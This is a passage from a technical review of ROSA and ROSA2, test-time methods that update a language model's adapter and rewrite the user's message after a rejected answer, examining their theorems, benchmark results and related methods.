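For long answers, the condition is practically impossible to meet. The $p$ in the theorems is the probability of the entire answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its word pieces. If a solution has 500 word pieces and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, then $p$ is $0.9^{500}$, about $10^{-23}$. With $\beta=1$, the guaranteed improvement is also around $10^{-23}$. Ten such rejections would guarantee essentially no improvement on the starting divergence of 1.61 in the librarian example from the background section.

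The size of the parameter update does not shrink in the same way. Let $g$ be the gradient of $\ln p$, so that $J=p\,g^{\top}$. Putting this into the formula for the update gives

$$\Delta\theta=-\left(1-\frac{e^{-1/\beta}}{Z}\right)\frac{g}{\|g\|^2}$$

The factor of $p$ has cancelled. For a very unlikely answer with $\beta=1$, the number in brackets is 0.632, compared with 0.579 when $p$ is 0.20. The error terms therefore stay at an ordinary size while the guaranteed gain nearly vanishes. Wei and colleagues argue in the main text that a small $p$ keeps the update small, but they note in the appendix that the probability alone does not bound the size of the update.

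The cancellation also explains how ROSA could work in practice even where the theorems give no guarantee. To first order, the update lowers $\ln p$ for the whole answer by 0.632, regardless of its length. Spread evenly over 500 word pieces, this would lower the probability of each from 0.9 to about 0.899. The real change is less even, because word pieces with probability close to 1 have very small gradients, so most of the change falls on those with lower probability. Some of these may be where the solution went wrong, but the update also lowers the probability of correct steps to which the model gave a lower probability.

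If a program followed the published equations literally in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the factor of $p^2$ in the matrix $J^{\top}J$ would round to zero, because it is about $10^{-46}$ here and the smallest positive number available is about $10^{-45}$. A working program has to avoid this, perhaps by using logarithms or an average probability per word piece. The README for Wei and colleagues' code lists separate scripts for the output layer and the hidden state, but it doesn't specify which probability they use.

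If an average of 0.9 per word piece replaced $p$, the target formula would give an average of about 0.77. Over 500 word pieces, this would change $\ln p$ by more than a hundred times as much as the published equation does. The theorems would not cover this version, because they concern the probabilities of whole answers.

### Accuracy within ten turns

The evidence for ROSA is therefore mainly experimental. This table compares ordinary conversation with ROSA when ROSA uses a binary reward and has its adapter on the output layer. MMLU-Redux is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems.

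| Model | MATH (%) | MMLU-Redux (%) | HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.0 → 50.2 | 18.6 → 33.4 | 41.5 → 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.0 → 63.4 | 45.4 → 62.2 | 57.9 → 63.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.8 → 65.8 | 51.4 → 67.3 | 78.0 → 81.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.4 → 87.8 | 73.6 → 85.1 | 85.4 → 87.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 5.2 → 7.8 | 30.5 → 41.1 | 25.0 → 39.0 |

ROSA improves every figure in the table, and the gain on MATH is still more than 11 points for the largest model. On the harder AIME 2025 competition, Qwen3-8B rose from 16.7% to 30.0%, though with only 30 problems, this means it solved nine instead of five. There were exceptions elsewhere, such as Qwen3-0.6B, which fell from 12.2% to 9.1% on GPQA-diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

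Some of these scores are strangely low. MMLU questions have four options, so someone guessing at random, with no memory of earlier guesses, would find the right one within ten tries 94% of the time. No model in the table reaches 94%, with or without ROSA. On GPQA-diamond, which also has four options, the smallest model scores below 25% after ten turns, which is worse than the expected score from a single random guess. Repeating rejected options could bring a score below 94% but not below 25%, so many responses must have contained no answer that the checker could read.

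The gains might therefore not come only from better mathematics. If a model keeps giving the same rejected option, an update that makes its last answer less likely can help without adding any knowledge of the subject. If a model keeps running out of space before it states an answer, an update that shortens its reasoning will also raise the score. The 5.2% on MATH for a DeepSeek model trained specifically for reasoning looks like an example of the second case. Counting unreadable and repeated answers separately would show how much of the gain comes from better mathematics.

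The figures for Qwen3-0.6B, the model used in most of the detailed experiments, are also inconsistent with each other. Wei and colleagues report "correction uplift", the share of problems failed at the first attempt that the model later solves. For MATH, it is 17.4% without ROSA and 48.9% with it. Together with the final scores, these figures imply that the model solved about 9% of the problems at the first attempt in the baseline run and about 3% in the ROSA run. These two percentages should be nearly equal, because the unmodified model makes the first attempt in both runs. For Qwen3-8B, both are about 43%.

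Repeating the experiment also changed the results. In the ROSA2 paper, Wei and colleagues report that Qwen3-0.6B scores 19.6% on MATH at baseline and 66.2% with ROSA, the latter 16 points higher than in the ROSA paper. Qwen3-8B scores 50.0% at baseline and 62.2% with ROSA. ROSA helps in both papers, but the size of its benefit is uncertain, and small differences between methods deserve little weight.

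Wei and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B scores 65.8% on MATH with ROSA, which needs no training stage, compared with 63.8% after supervised training on multi-turn conversations and 66.2% after multi-turn reinforcement learning. ROSA starts from the original model and can adapt only after a rejection, whereas the trained models start each problem with their improvements already in place.

ROSA can also work when feedback comes much later. Wei and colleagues tested it on UI-TARS-7B, a model that operates computers and phones using images of the screen. The model took about 15 actions before it received feedback on whether the task had succeeded, and ROSA made one update from the whole failed attempt. With a binary reward, success rose from 13.2% to 16.7% on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, and from 27.6% to 30.3% on AndroidWorld.

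The same equations allow updates from accepted answers, but the standard protocol doesn't use them because it stops at the first success. An experiment on BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of difficult programming tasks, tested carrying updates over from one task to the next. Qwen3-8B solved 3% of the tasks with no updates, 14% with updates from rejections that reset after each task, 16% when the updates from rejections carried over, and 19% when updates from accepted programs carried over as well. Updates from rejections within a single task therefore account for 11 of the 16 points gained. ROSA also works with graded scores for personal preferences, and it raised the average match to simulated people's preferences from 3.78 to 4.40 out of 5.

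### The step, the price and the feedback

Wei and colleagues attribute ROSA's success to computing a target policy before solving for the update. To test this, they compared ROSA with a simpler reinforcement-learning method that estimates the gradient of the same objective from the one rejected answer and takes a step along it. The simpler method did barely better than ordinary conversation. On MATH, it scored 26.2% with Qwen3-0.6B and 59.6% with Qwen3-8B, while ROSA scored 50.2% and 65.8%.

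According to the equations, though, the two methods should move the parameters in the same direction. The gradient estimate from a single rejected answer is a multiple of $-J^{\top}$, and so is ROSA's update. The KL penalty doesn't change this at the start of the step, because the new policy still equals the old one. With plain gradient steps, the methods differ only in step length. ROSA's formula scales the step to the steepness of the gradient, which is an advantage if the user won't wait for the step length to be tuned. But the simpler method might close much of the gap with a better step length, which could be checked by testing several.

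The results for $\beta$ also suggest that ROSA needs little tuning. Wei and colleagues tried values from 0.25 to 1.75 on MATH. Smaller values often gave faster gains in the early turns, but all of them reached a similar accuracy after ten turns. The test is narrower than it appears, because this sevenfold change in $\beta$ changes the step for a long answer by a factor of only a little more than two. If a rejected answer had a probability of 0.20, its target probability is about 0.005 with $\beta=0.25$ and 0.124 with $\beta=1.75$, but the number multiplying the gradient falls only from 0.98 to 0.44. After a rejection, that number can't exceed 1 even if $\beta$ is close to zero, which may be one reason the method is stable.

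The wording of the feedback made little difference either. With Qwen3-0.6B and the binary reward, ROSA scored 50.2% with the default message, 48.4% when the user only said "Incorrect", and 52.6% with a gentler message that suggested reviewing the earlier steps. Replacing the binary reward with a judge model's graded score gave 52.2%. The MATH scores in the main results are all multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests a sample of 500 problems. A score near 50% on that many problems has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so all these differences could be due to chance.

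Updating on more rejected answers per turn didn't help much. In one variant, the model wrote four answers at each turn, and if all four were wrong, ROSA averaged the four updates. The variant allowed up to 40 attempts at each problem instead of 10, but raised accuracy only from 50.2% to 52.6%.

Information about where the answer went wrong helped much more. Wei and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as a process reward model, which grades each step of a solution instead of only the final result. When a step got a negative grade, ROSA applied the update to that step. Accuracy rose to 60.4%, and the average number of turns fell from 6.9 to 5.8. This makes sense because a whole-answer update penalizes correct and incorrect steps alike. A single step is also short enough for the theorems to be somewhat informative, since 20 word pieces with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of about 0.12.

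However, a user who can point to the faulty step gives much more information than a thumbs-down. GPT-5.2 is also far stronger than the 0.6-billion-parameter model it was grading. A text-only method might gain just as much from feedback on which step was wrong, so the result is better evidence for detailed feedback than for using it to update the parameters.

### TTRL, SLOT and Reflexion

Other methods change a model's parameters during use without any reaction from a user. In TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model writes many answers to the same question. The system treats the most common final result as correct, rewards the answers that agree with it and trains the model on those rewards. This can work well when the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake. If its most common answer is wrong, training makes that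 answer more likely, and a user's rejection would be most valuable in this situation.

*SLOT* (2025) introduced a method that needs no sample answers. For each prompt, it trains one vector for a few steps and adds it to the final hidden state, just before the output layer. The vector is trained to predict the text of the prompt itself, which adapts the model to the request before it writes anything. The method stores and reuses the last layer's outputs, so the extra steps add little computation. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 57.54% to 66.19%. Unlike ROSA, SLOT can therefore improve the first answer, but it learns nothing from a rejection because it trains on the prompt, which was there before the user reacted.

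Wei and colleagues compared these methods with ROSA and several text-only methods on MATH, using Qwen3-0.6B and allowing at most ten answers or turns per problem.

| Method | What it changes | What it learns from | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | Context grows | Stock message | 26.0 |
| TextGrad, before testing | Prompt | Sample of training problems | 29.4 |
| Best of ten answers | Nothing | Choice among answers | 36.4 |
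| Reflexion | Context | The model's notes on its failures | 39.2 |
| SLOT | Hidden-state vector | Text of the prompt | 40.4 |
| TTRL | Parameters | Agreement among answers | 45.4 |
| ROSA | Adapter on output layer | Binary reward | 50.2 |

ROSA ranks first and is faster than the other two methods that train at test time. The TTRL result needs some caution. The ROSA2 paper describes TTRL as optimising the policy at each turn from a reward signal, whereas the original votes over many answers, so the version in the comparison may have been different. Ten answers would also be a small sample for a vote, particularly with a model that rarely solves the problem.

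SLOT is a more informative comparison because ROSA's hidden-state version also changes a single vector in the same place. That version scored 50.8% on MATH, about ten points above SLOT. This suggests that a rejection contains useful information that the prompt lacks, although part of the gap may come from differences in how the two methods compute their vectors.

The comparison with sampling is less fair. ROSA gets credit if any of its ten answers is right, but the 36.4% for the best of ten independent answers probably wasn't scored that way. When a reward model chose among ten answers, the score was 37.8%, and no reward model could beat a perfect choice from the same ten. A fairer comparison would use the share of problems with at least one correct answer among ten independent ones, which is probably higher than either number.

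Wei and colleagues note that Reflexion's score depends on how well the model can criticise itself. A 0.6-billion-parameter model does this poorly. The TextGrad score in the table comes from one prompt that the researchers optimised beforehand and left unchanged, so they could not adjust it after the model failed a particular problem. When Wei and colleagues ran TextGrad during the conversation in the ROSA2 experiments, the same small model reached 65.0% on MATH, only 1.2 points behind ROSA.

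## How ROSA2 does both

After each rejection, ROSA2 edits the user's message with TextGrad and updates an adapter using ROSA's rule. The updated model then answers the edited message.

### A conversation, turn by turn

Suppose the librarian asks ROSA2 for the notice about closing early, and the model has only three possible notices to choose from: a formal one of three paragraphs (probability 0.60), a single paragraph with an apology (0.30), and a single short sentence (0.10). The librarian would accept only the short sentence. The numbers are made up, but the steps follow the algorithm in Wei and colleagues' paper.

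The adapter adds nothing at the start, so the unmodified model answers first, and it receives the librarian's request as written. (The product of the adapter's column and row starts at zero, but one of the two must be nonzero. If both were zero, their gradients would be zero too, and the adapter would never change.) The model writes the formal notice. The librarian replies, "No, nobody will read all that on a door", and the reward is −1.

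In the text step, the critic reads the formal notice and the reply and writes a new instruction, perhaps "This notice will hang on a door. Make it short enough to read while walking past." ROSA2 adds the formal notice to the conversation history, followed by this instruction instead of the librarian's words. In the adapter step, ROSA2 computes a target policy that makes the formal notice less likely. With $\beta=1$, its probability falls to 0.36, and the other two probabilities rise by the same factor, to 0.48 and 0.16. For simplicity, we assume that the adapter reaches this target exactly.

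With the adapter step alone, the apologetic notice would now be the most likely answer. Suppose the new instruction multiplies the odds of the short notice against the other two by six, which raises its probability to 0.54, but the model happens to write the apologetic notice instead.

This time the librarian clicks the thumbs-down button and writes nothing. The adapter step needs only the −1, so it runs as before. In the text step, the critic has to make up the whole instruction from the rejected notice and the earlier conversation, and ROSA2 stores it in the history as a message the librarian never wrote. Suppose the critic guesses well and asks for one sentence with no apology. The model writes the short notice, the librarian accepts it, and ROSA2 stops.

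| Stage | Formal | Apologetic | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After the first adapter step | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Turn 2, with the first rewritten instruction added | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| After the second adapter step | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.64 |

If the librarian had kept rejecting notices, ROSA2 would have stopped at the tenth and returned it anyway. It would have adapted only nine times, since there is no point in adapting after the last answer. The algorithm has no step for withdrawing an instruction or reversing an adapter update that didn't help, so both stay in place until the conversation ends. The next conversation starts with an empty adapter, so the librarian would probably get a formal notice again next week.

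### The joint loss

The derivation treats the user's message $x$ and the adapter's parameters $\theta$ as two variables in one optimisation problem. The target $\pi^*$ comes from ROSA's formula, which multiplies each answer's probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy that produced the rejected answer, by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and divides by a constant $Z$. The loss is the divergence between this target and the model's policy:

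$$\mathcal{L}(x,\theta)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,\theta)\big)=\text{constant}-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[\ln\pi(y\mid x,\theta)\big]$$

This is called the forward KL divergence because the target comes first. ROSA's objective amounts to minimising the divergence in the opposite order. The two orders can lead to different approximations when a small adapter can't match the target. The forward version mainly penalises a model for giving low probability to answers that the target makes likely. It is also convenient to estimate, because a weighted average over the old model's answers can replace the average over the target.

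For small changes $dx$ and $d\theta$, the loss changes by

$$d\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big(\nabla_x\ln\pi\cdot dx+\nabla_\theta\ln\pi\cdot d\theta\big)\Big]$$

The first part of this total derivative is the effect of changing the context, and the second is the effect of changing the parameters. Wei and colleagues conclude that approaching the best joint policy requires changing both at once. That doesn't follow from the equation, because a sum can fall when only one of its parts changes.

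For small changes, the two effects add, so the derivative gives no reason to expect a superadditive gain. Large changes can combine differently. In the librarian example, the adapter step alone raises the chance of a short notice by 0.06, the instruction alone raises it by 0.30, and both together raise it by 0.44. This gain is superadditive because two independent effects multiply and the starting probability is low, not because either step made the other more effective.

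### Where the algorithm departs from the derivation

The algorithm writes the text step as $x^*=x-\nabla_{\text{text}}\mathcal{L}$, but the "gradient" ROSA2 takes from TextGrad is written advice, which can't be subtracted from text. A real gradient exists for the lists of numbers that represent word pieces inside the model, but a small step along it would rarely land on the numbers for another word piece. The context part of the derivative also makes sense only for the next answer, because the user's message arrives after the rejected answer and can't have affected its probability.

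A more serious problem is that a good rewrite can raise the loss. After the first rejection, ROSA2 has a reward for the formal notice only, so its target probabilities for the three notices are 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16, and the loss starts at 0.12. The adapter step alone brings the loss to zero, although the model would still write the short notice only 16% of the time. Adding the rewritten instruction raises the loss to 0.30, even though it makes the librarian far more likely to get an acceptable notice. If ROSA2 had the true rewards for all three notices, the same two changes would cut the loss from 0.41 to 0.08. The instruction helps because it contains information about what the librarian wants that a single reward of −1 lacks. The usefulness of the text step therefore depends on the quality of the critic's advice, which the derivation does not guarantee.

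The parameter part has a different problem, because its weights are positive even for rejected answers. With $\beta=1$, the weight $e^{r/\beta}$ is 0.37 for a rejected answer and 1 for an answer with no reward, so the equation pushes every answer's probability up, and the rejected one's least. Since probabilities must add up to 1, the rejected answer becomes less likely when the average covers all answers. But ROSA2 has only one answer per turn, and applying the equation to that answer alone would make the rejected notice more likely.

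Wei and colleagues' original ROSA rule avoids this mistake because it uses the target probability minus the current one, and this difference is negative after a rejection. The ROSA2 appendix also describes the update as lowering the failed answer's probability, so the program presumably uses the same difference.

Wei and colleagues' paper is less clear about how far the adapter moves. Its introduction mentions "closed-form updates", as in ROSA, where a formula sets the length of the step, but its algorithm and list of settings give a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.0001. For a long answer, ROSA's formula lowers $\ln p$ by about 0.632, where $p$ is the answer's probability. A plain gradient step on $\ln p$ with that learning rate would match this only if the squared length of the gradient were about 6,300. The difference could matter a lot to anyone reproducing ROSA2, because in the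 ROSA experiments a simple gradient method did barely better than ordinary conversation.

### The order of the two steps

Both steps use the same failed answer, and neither depends on the other's result, so ROSA2 can run them in parallel. With Qwen3-8B, each step takes about 30 seconds, and running them together roughly halves the wait between turns.

As a result, a rewritten instruction has no effect on the adapter step that runs alongside it. The first update in the librarian's conversation uses the formal notice, which the model wrote from the original request. The new instruction can help the adapter only after turn 2, when ROSA2 updates on the apologetic notice, which the model wrote with that instruction in its context. If the librarian had accepted the second notice, the instruction would never have influenced an update. In a conversation that runs for all ten turns, at most eight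 of the nine updates can benefit from a rewritten instruction.

Wei and colleagues' summary for general readers describes a different order, in which the system first clarifies the feedback and then uses the clarified instruction to "rewire" the model. But their paper says that changing the text prepares for changing the parameters over the course of a conversation, which is consistent with the algorithm.

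The parallel order also changes how vague feedback can do harm. When a user complains that "the tone is off", the next adapter step uses the −1 and the previous answer but not the wording, so the update would be the same if the user had only said "No". Wei and colleagues warn that a direct parameter update on this complaint would be ambiguous, but here the wording can affect only later updates, through the answers the model writes after reading it.

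ROSA2 could instead wait for the rewrite, recalculate the failed answer's probability with the new instruction in the context, and then update the adapter. In the example, the instruction alone would lower the formal notice's probability from 0.60 to 0.40, leaving less for the adapter to correct. The user would have to wait longer, and the update would depend more on whether the critic guessed right.

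### Push and pull

Wei and colleagues describe the adapter step as a push away from the failed answer and the text step as a pull towards a better one. The librarian's first rejection shows why a push may not be enough. It lowered the formal notice's probability by 0.24, but 0.18 of that went to the apologetic notice and only 0.06 to the short one, because the apologetic notice was more likely to begin with. An instruction to be brief can favour the short notice directly. After the silent click, however, the direction to be brief came entirely from the critic.

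This account fits the algorithm better than the paper's other explanation, in which the text step clears up misunderstandings and the adapter step makes the model more capable. As in ROSA, the update seems mostly to draw out abilities the model already has.

ROSA2 also never determines whether a particular failure came from a misunderstanding or a lack of ability, although that question motivated it. Every rejection triggers both steps, which is a reasonable hedge when the cause is unknown. But if the model understood a maths problem and made an arithmetic slip, the critic still writes a new instruction, which may introduce a misunderstanding. If the model misread the request, the adapter step still makes its answer less likely, even if that answer would have been good for the request as the model read it.

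### Settings

Wei and colleagues use the following settings in their main experiments.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Turns per problem | At most 10 |
| Answers per turn | 1 |
| Adapter rank | 1 |
| Adapter scaling number (LoRA alpha) | 8 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 |
| $\beta$ | 1 |
| Critic | The base model |
| Text edits per turn | 1 |

ROSA2 uses a small adapter and no outside critic, so its results are unlikely to come from a large trainable module or a stronger model's advice. The other multi-turn methods start from the same model and prompt and also get one answer per turn. A critic's text doesn't count toward that limit, so methods with a critic use more computation per turn than ordinary conversation.

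With one text edit per turn, the critic never compares several rewrites, and each edit is tested only by the model's next answer. The text step can use methods other than TextGrad. When Wei and colleagues replaced it with Reflexion-style self-criticism, accuracy on MATH was nearly the same, at 81.6% compared with 80.8% for TextGrad.

If ROSA2 gets the same stock message after a wrong answer as the baseline does, anything specific in the rewritten instruction must come from the critic's reading of the failed answer. The benchmarks would then mostly test how well a model can criticise its own work in the text step. Testing how well it can interpret a complaint would require users who give specific feedback.

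## The arguments for combining context and parameter updates

Running both of ROSA2's steps takes more computation per turn than running either alone, so there should be a reason to expect better results from combining them. Wei and colleagues support the combination with two theorems and an argument about why models fail. Work on training methods adds an argument about how long each kind of change should last. The main objection is that updating context and updating parameters may be two ways of making the same change.

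### Misunderstanding and inability

ROSA2 is based on the idea that failures come from a mix of ambiguous requests and missing ability, so rewriting the context or updating the parameters alone eventually stops helping. Wei and colleagues say that rewriting alone leads to a "deficit trap", where the model understands the request but can't carry it out, and that updating alone leads to an "overfitting trap", where the parameters have adjusted to an ambiguous request.

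Suppose a model fails on 100 requests. It misunderstands 40, lacks the ability for 30, and has both problems with the other 30. A perfect rewrite alone would fix 40 and a perfect parameter update alone would fix 30, but together they would fix all 100. That is 30 more than the sum of their separate gains, because 30 requests need both remedies. Failures that either remedy could fix have the opposite effect, because the sum counts them twice.

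Each remedy probably works on more than one kind of failure. Rewording a prompt for school maths raised one model's score by 16 points, and ROSA improved the match to people's hidden preferences without rewriting anything. Competition maths problems are complete and precise, so models should rarely misunderstand them, yet rewriting raised Qwen3-0.6B's score on MATH from 19.6% to 65.0%. The rewrites probably did something other than clear up misunderstandings, perhaps by adding general advice or a reminder to box the answer.

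The main evidence for the traps is an experiment in which Wei and colleagues switched from one method to the other at turn 5 and progress resumed. This is a good reason to try a second method when the first stalls, but it doesn't show why the first stalled. To support their claim that updating on ambiguous conversations is dangerous, they cite Li and colleagues' paper on TPO, a method that never updates parameters. A more direct test would first sort the failures, for instance by asking the model to restate each request, and then try both methods on each group.

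### Does a clearer request shrink the parameter update?

Theorem 4.1 in the ROSA2 paper concerns the length of ROSA's update, $\|\Delta\theta(x)\|$, when the model reads message $x$. Suppose a rewritten message $x^*$ brings the model closer to the user's ideal policy:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{user}}\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x^*))<D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{user}}\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))$$

The theorem concludes that $\|\Delta\theta(x^*)\|<\|\Delta\theta(x)\|$. This would be a real advantage, since ROSA relies on a linear approximation that works best for small updates.

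The proof starts from the residual $R(x)$, the difference between ROSA's target policy and the current one. The length of the update is at most $\|R(x)\|/\sigma_{\min}(J)$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the parameters and $\sigma_{\min}(J)$ is its smallest singular value. Wei and colleagues argue that a policy closer to the user's must also be closer to the target, because the target "is constructed based on" the user's policy. The residual and the bound are therefore smaller, and they conclude that the update is smaller too.

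The last step doesn't follow, because a quantity with a smaller upper bound can still be the larger one. The proof ends with an "≈" that treats the original update as equal to its upper bound. The proof also uses the same constant for both messages, although $J$ changes with the context.

The step about the target is also wrong. ROSA's target comes from the model's own policy and one rejected answer. The revised ROSA paper describes the zero reward for unseen answers as a stand-in for a single turn, not an assumption about what the user values. A rewrite can therefore bring the model closer to what the user values while moving it further from the target.

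For example, a question might have nine possible answers, of which the user accepts only one. The model assigns probability 0.2 to the right answer and 0.1 to each of the eight wrong ones. Rewriting the message rules out seven wrong answers and leaves the right answer and the remaining wrong one with probability 0.5 each. With or without the rewrite, the model outputs that wrong answer and the user rejects it. Each answer has its own adjustable score, or logit, and its probability is proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. We set $\beta=1$.

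| | Original message | Rewritten message |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the user's policy | 1.61 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the rejected answer | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| Target for that answer | 0.039 | 0.269 |
| Required fall in probability | 0.061 | 0.231 |
| Length of the residual | 0.065 | 0.327 |
| Length of the smallest logit update | 0.633 | 0.654 |

The rewrite more than halves the divergence from the user's policy, but the residual grows fivefold and the update becomes slightly longer, so the theorem is false as stated.

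The theorem's conclusion does hold in some cases. In the librarian example, the instruction to be brief lowers the probability of the rejected formal notice from 0.60 to 0.40. This reduces the required fall in that probability from 0.24 to 0.20, and the smallest logit update from 0.80 to 0.68. In the nine-answer example, by contrast, the rewrite made the rejected answer more likely. A correct theorem would need a condition on the rejected answer and another on how the gradient changes.

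For long answers, ROSA's formula gives an update of length about $0.632/\|g\|$ when $\beta=1$, where $g$ is the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to the parameters. A clearer request therefore shortens the update only if it makes that log-probability more sensitive to the parameters, and there is no obvious reason why it should.

Wei and colleagues report that ROSA2 made smaller parameter updates than ROSA on MATH with Qwen3-8B, although both methods began with the same adapter. The size of ROSA2's updates fell from 0.0352 at turn 1 to 0.0114 at turn 5 and 0.0021 at turn 10.

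These measurements fit the idea behind the theorem, but other explanations are possible. Solved problems leave the experiment, so by the later turns the two methods are working on different sets of failures. A shorter update is also hard to interpret, because it would imply a steeper gradient under ROSA's formula but a flatter one under the plain gradient step in ROSA2's settings. A short update isn't a benefit in itself, since an update of zero would leave the model unchanged.

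### The joint bound

Theorem 4.2 extends ROSA's bound on the final policy to cover changes in the text:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{user}}\,\|\,\pi_T)\le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{user}}\,\|\,\pi_0)-C\sum_{t}p_t+\frac{\bar L}{2}\sum_t\left(\|\Delta x_t\|^2+\|\Delta\theta_t\|^2\right)$$

$p_t$ is the probability of the answer rejected at turn $t$, given the rewritten text. $\|\Delta x_t\|$ is the size of the text change, measured between the vectors that represent word pieces inside the model. The constant $\bar L$ limits how sharply the divergence curves as text and parameters change. Wei and colleagues present the theorem as a guarantee of faster convergence.

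The paper never shows that this bound is lower than the bound for either method alone. Compared with the parameter-only bound, it adds a penalty for changing the text. Its constant is also at least as large, because $\bar L$ includes the curvature for the parameters plus a term for their interaction with the text. To be lower, the joint bound needs either much smaller parameter updates, which Theorem 4.1 was supposed to provide, or a larger improvement term.

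Wei and colleagues say rewriting enlarges the improvement term by making answers the user wants more likely. But $p_t$ is the probability of an answer the user rejected, so in the librarian example, the instruction would cut the improvement guaranteed for rejecting the formal notice from 0.38 to 0.25. Even a lower joint bound wouldn't prove faster convergence, because upper bounds don't show which method gets closer to the user's policy.

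The bound also lacks the fitting error $\epsilon_k$ that Wei and colleagues include in the revised ROSA theorem. The ROSA2 proof expands the divergence to second order but keeps only the squared terms, so it omits the first-order effect of missing the target, which can be large.

Suppose the librarian's adapter has one parameter, which can only move probability between the formal and apologetic notices. After the rejection, ROSA's rule lowers the formal notice's probability from 0.60 to 0.36, as required. The apologetic notice rises to 0.54, the short one stays at 0.10, and the divergence from the librarian's policy stays at 2.30. With the text unchanged, the penalty in ROSA2's bound is zero because this parameter doesn't affect the divergence. The bound therefore implies that the new divergence is at most $2.30-0.38=1.92$, which is false. The revised ROSA bound adds a fitting error of 0.61,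 which gives a correct but unhelpful limit of 2.53.

The bound also has no first-order term for the harm a bad rewrite can do. For example, if the critic's feedback is that the formal notice was too cold and should be warmer, the short notice may become less likely.

Wei and colleagues report that ROSA2's total change in text and parameters starts above ROSA's, and they attribute this to a large initial text change. But at turn 1 they measured a change of 0.0018 for the text and 0.0352 for the parameters. Unless the two sets of figures use different scales, the text change is far too small to explain the difference.

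### Fast text and slow parameters

*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) gives a different argument for using both. If only the parameters can change, training has to store every lesson in them, including lessons that matter only for the current task. Each update moves the model further from its original behaviour and may damage other abilities. Text in the context takes effect at once and is easy to change or delete. The paper therefore proposes keeping task-specific information in text and using parameters for general skills that should last.

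Proponents of combining the two also point out that text can carry more feedback than a reward. A binary reward provides at most one bit of information per attempt, whereas a model that rewrites prompts can read the whole attempt, along with any error messages. They report that the combination learns faster and drifts less from the original model than parameter training alone.

The argument gives little support to ROSA2's design, which doesn't assign temporary information to the text and lasting information to the adapter. ROSA2 changes both equally often and discards both when the conversation ends. Tiwari and colleagues' method does keep the trained parameters from one task to the next. But it makes six parameter updates after each round of prompt optimisation, so "fast" describes how quickly text takes effect more than how often the system revises it.

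For the librarian, Friday's closing time clearly belongs in the context. The dislike of long, apologetic notices will probably last, so a permanent adapter could store it, but a saved sentence could too and would be easier to correct. A permanent adapter makes more sense for preferences that are hard to put into words or too numerous to fit in the context.

### Context as a parameter change

If changing the context can have the same effect as changing the parameters, doing both may be redundant. This worry comes from how attention works. In an attention layer, each earlier word piece has two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The current word piece has a query, and the layer adds up the earlier values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query.

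In a simplified version called linear attention, the weight is just the product of key and query. Muhtar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *StreamAdapter*, use earlier work on this version to write the layer's output as

$$(W_0+\Delta W)\,q,\qquad \Delta W=\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}$$

where $q$ is the query, $W_0$ is the result without the extra context, and $v_i$ and $k_i$ are the values and keys of the context. If the context is one word piece with key (1, 0) and value (0, 2), a query of (3, 1) matches the key with weight 3, so the context adds (0, 6) to the output. Multiplying the query by the matrix $\Delta W$ gives the same (0, 6). The layer behaves as if someone had changed its parameters.

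Real models use a more complicated attention formula, but there is an exact result for them too. Let $a$ be the attention output without some piece of context, $\delta$ the change that the context makes to it, and $W$ the next matrix in the network. The following update reproduces the effect of the context without the context being there:

$$W'=W+\frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\|a\|^2}$$

Multiplying out gives $W'a=W(a+\delta)$, as required. Many other updates also satisfy this equation, but *Learning without training* (2025) proves that this one is the smallest rank-one update that does. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the exact result, under a mild condition, to a block modelled on Google's Gemma models.

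However, $a$ and $\delta$ differ for every word piece, so the update does too. Computing it also requires running the model with the context in place, which defeats the purpose of removing it. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) describes a reusable approximation, a single update fitted to the exact updates from many examples. The equivalence therefore holds for one step of the computation at a time, and doesn't imply that an adapter can replace an instruction in every conversation.

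Muhtar and colleagues trained a system called StreamAdapter to convert context into parameter updates. For each layer, it summarises the keys and values of worked examples in the context, then turns the summary into a temporary low-rank update, without computing gradients at test time. On six tasks that were not in StreamAdapter's training data, LLaMA-3-8B averaged 66.3% with no examples, 68.7% with ten examples in the context and 69.2% with StreamAdapter.

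This is good evidence that parameters can hold much of what a context provides, but StreamAdapter usually keeps a few examples as text. With the smaller TinyLlama model, it beat ordinary prompting on unfamiliar tasks when it converted 10 to 80% of the examples into parameter updates, but accuracy declined at 90% and 100%. Muhtar and colleagues suspect that the remaining text guides the update towards the right task. Worked examples also contain correct answers, so converting a series of rejections might be much harder.

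Another way to convert text is context distillation, which trains a model to answer without an instruction as it would with one. An adapter could learn to write the librarian's notices as if "one sentence, no apology" were always in the context. Tiwari and colleagues found that the performance of a simple version of distillation levelled off below that of their combined method, so conversion can lose something in practice.

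Even if context and parameters could express the same policies, the two steps might learn different things from a rejection. ROSA2's text step can use the user's words and the critic's general knowledge. The adapter step has only the rejected answer and the −1. The conversation already includes that answer and its rejection, so the adapter adds no new information about what the user wants.

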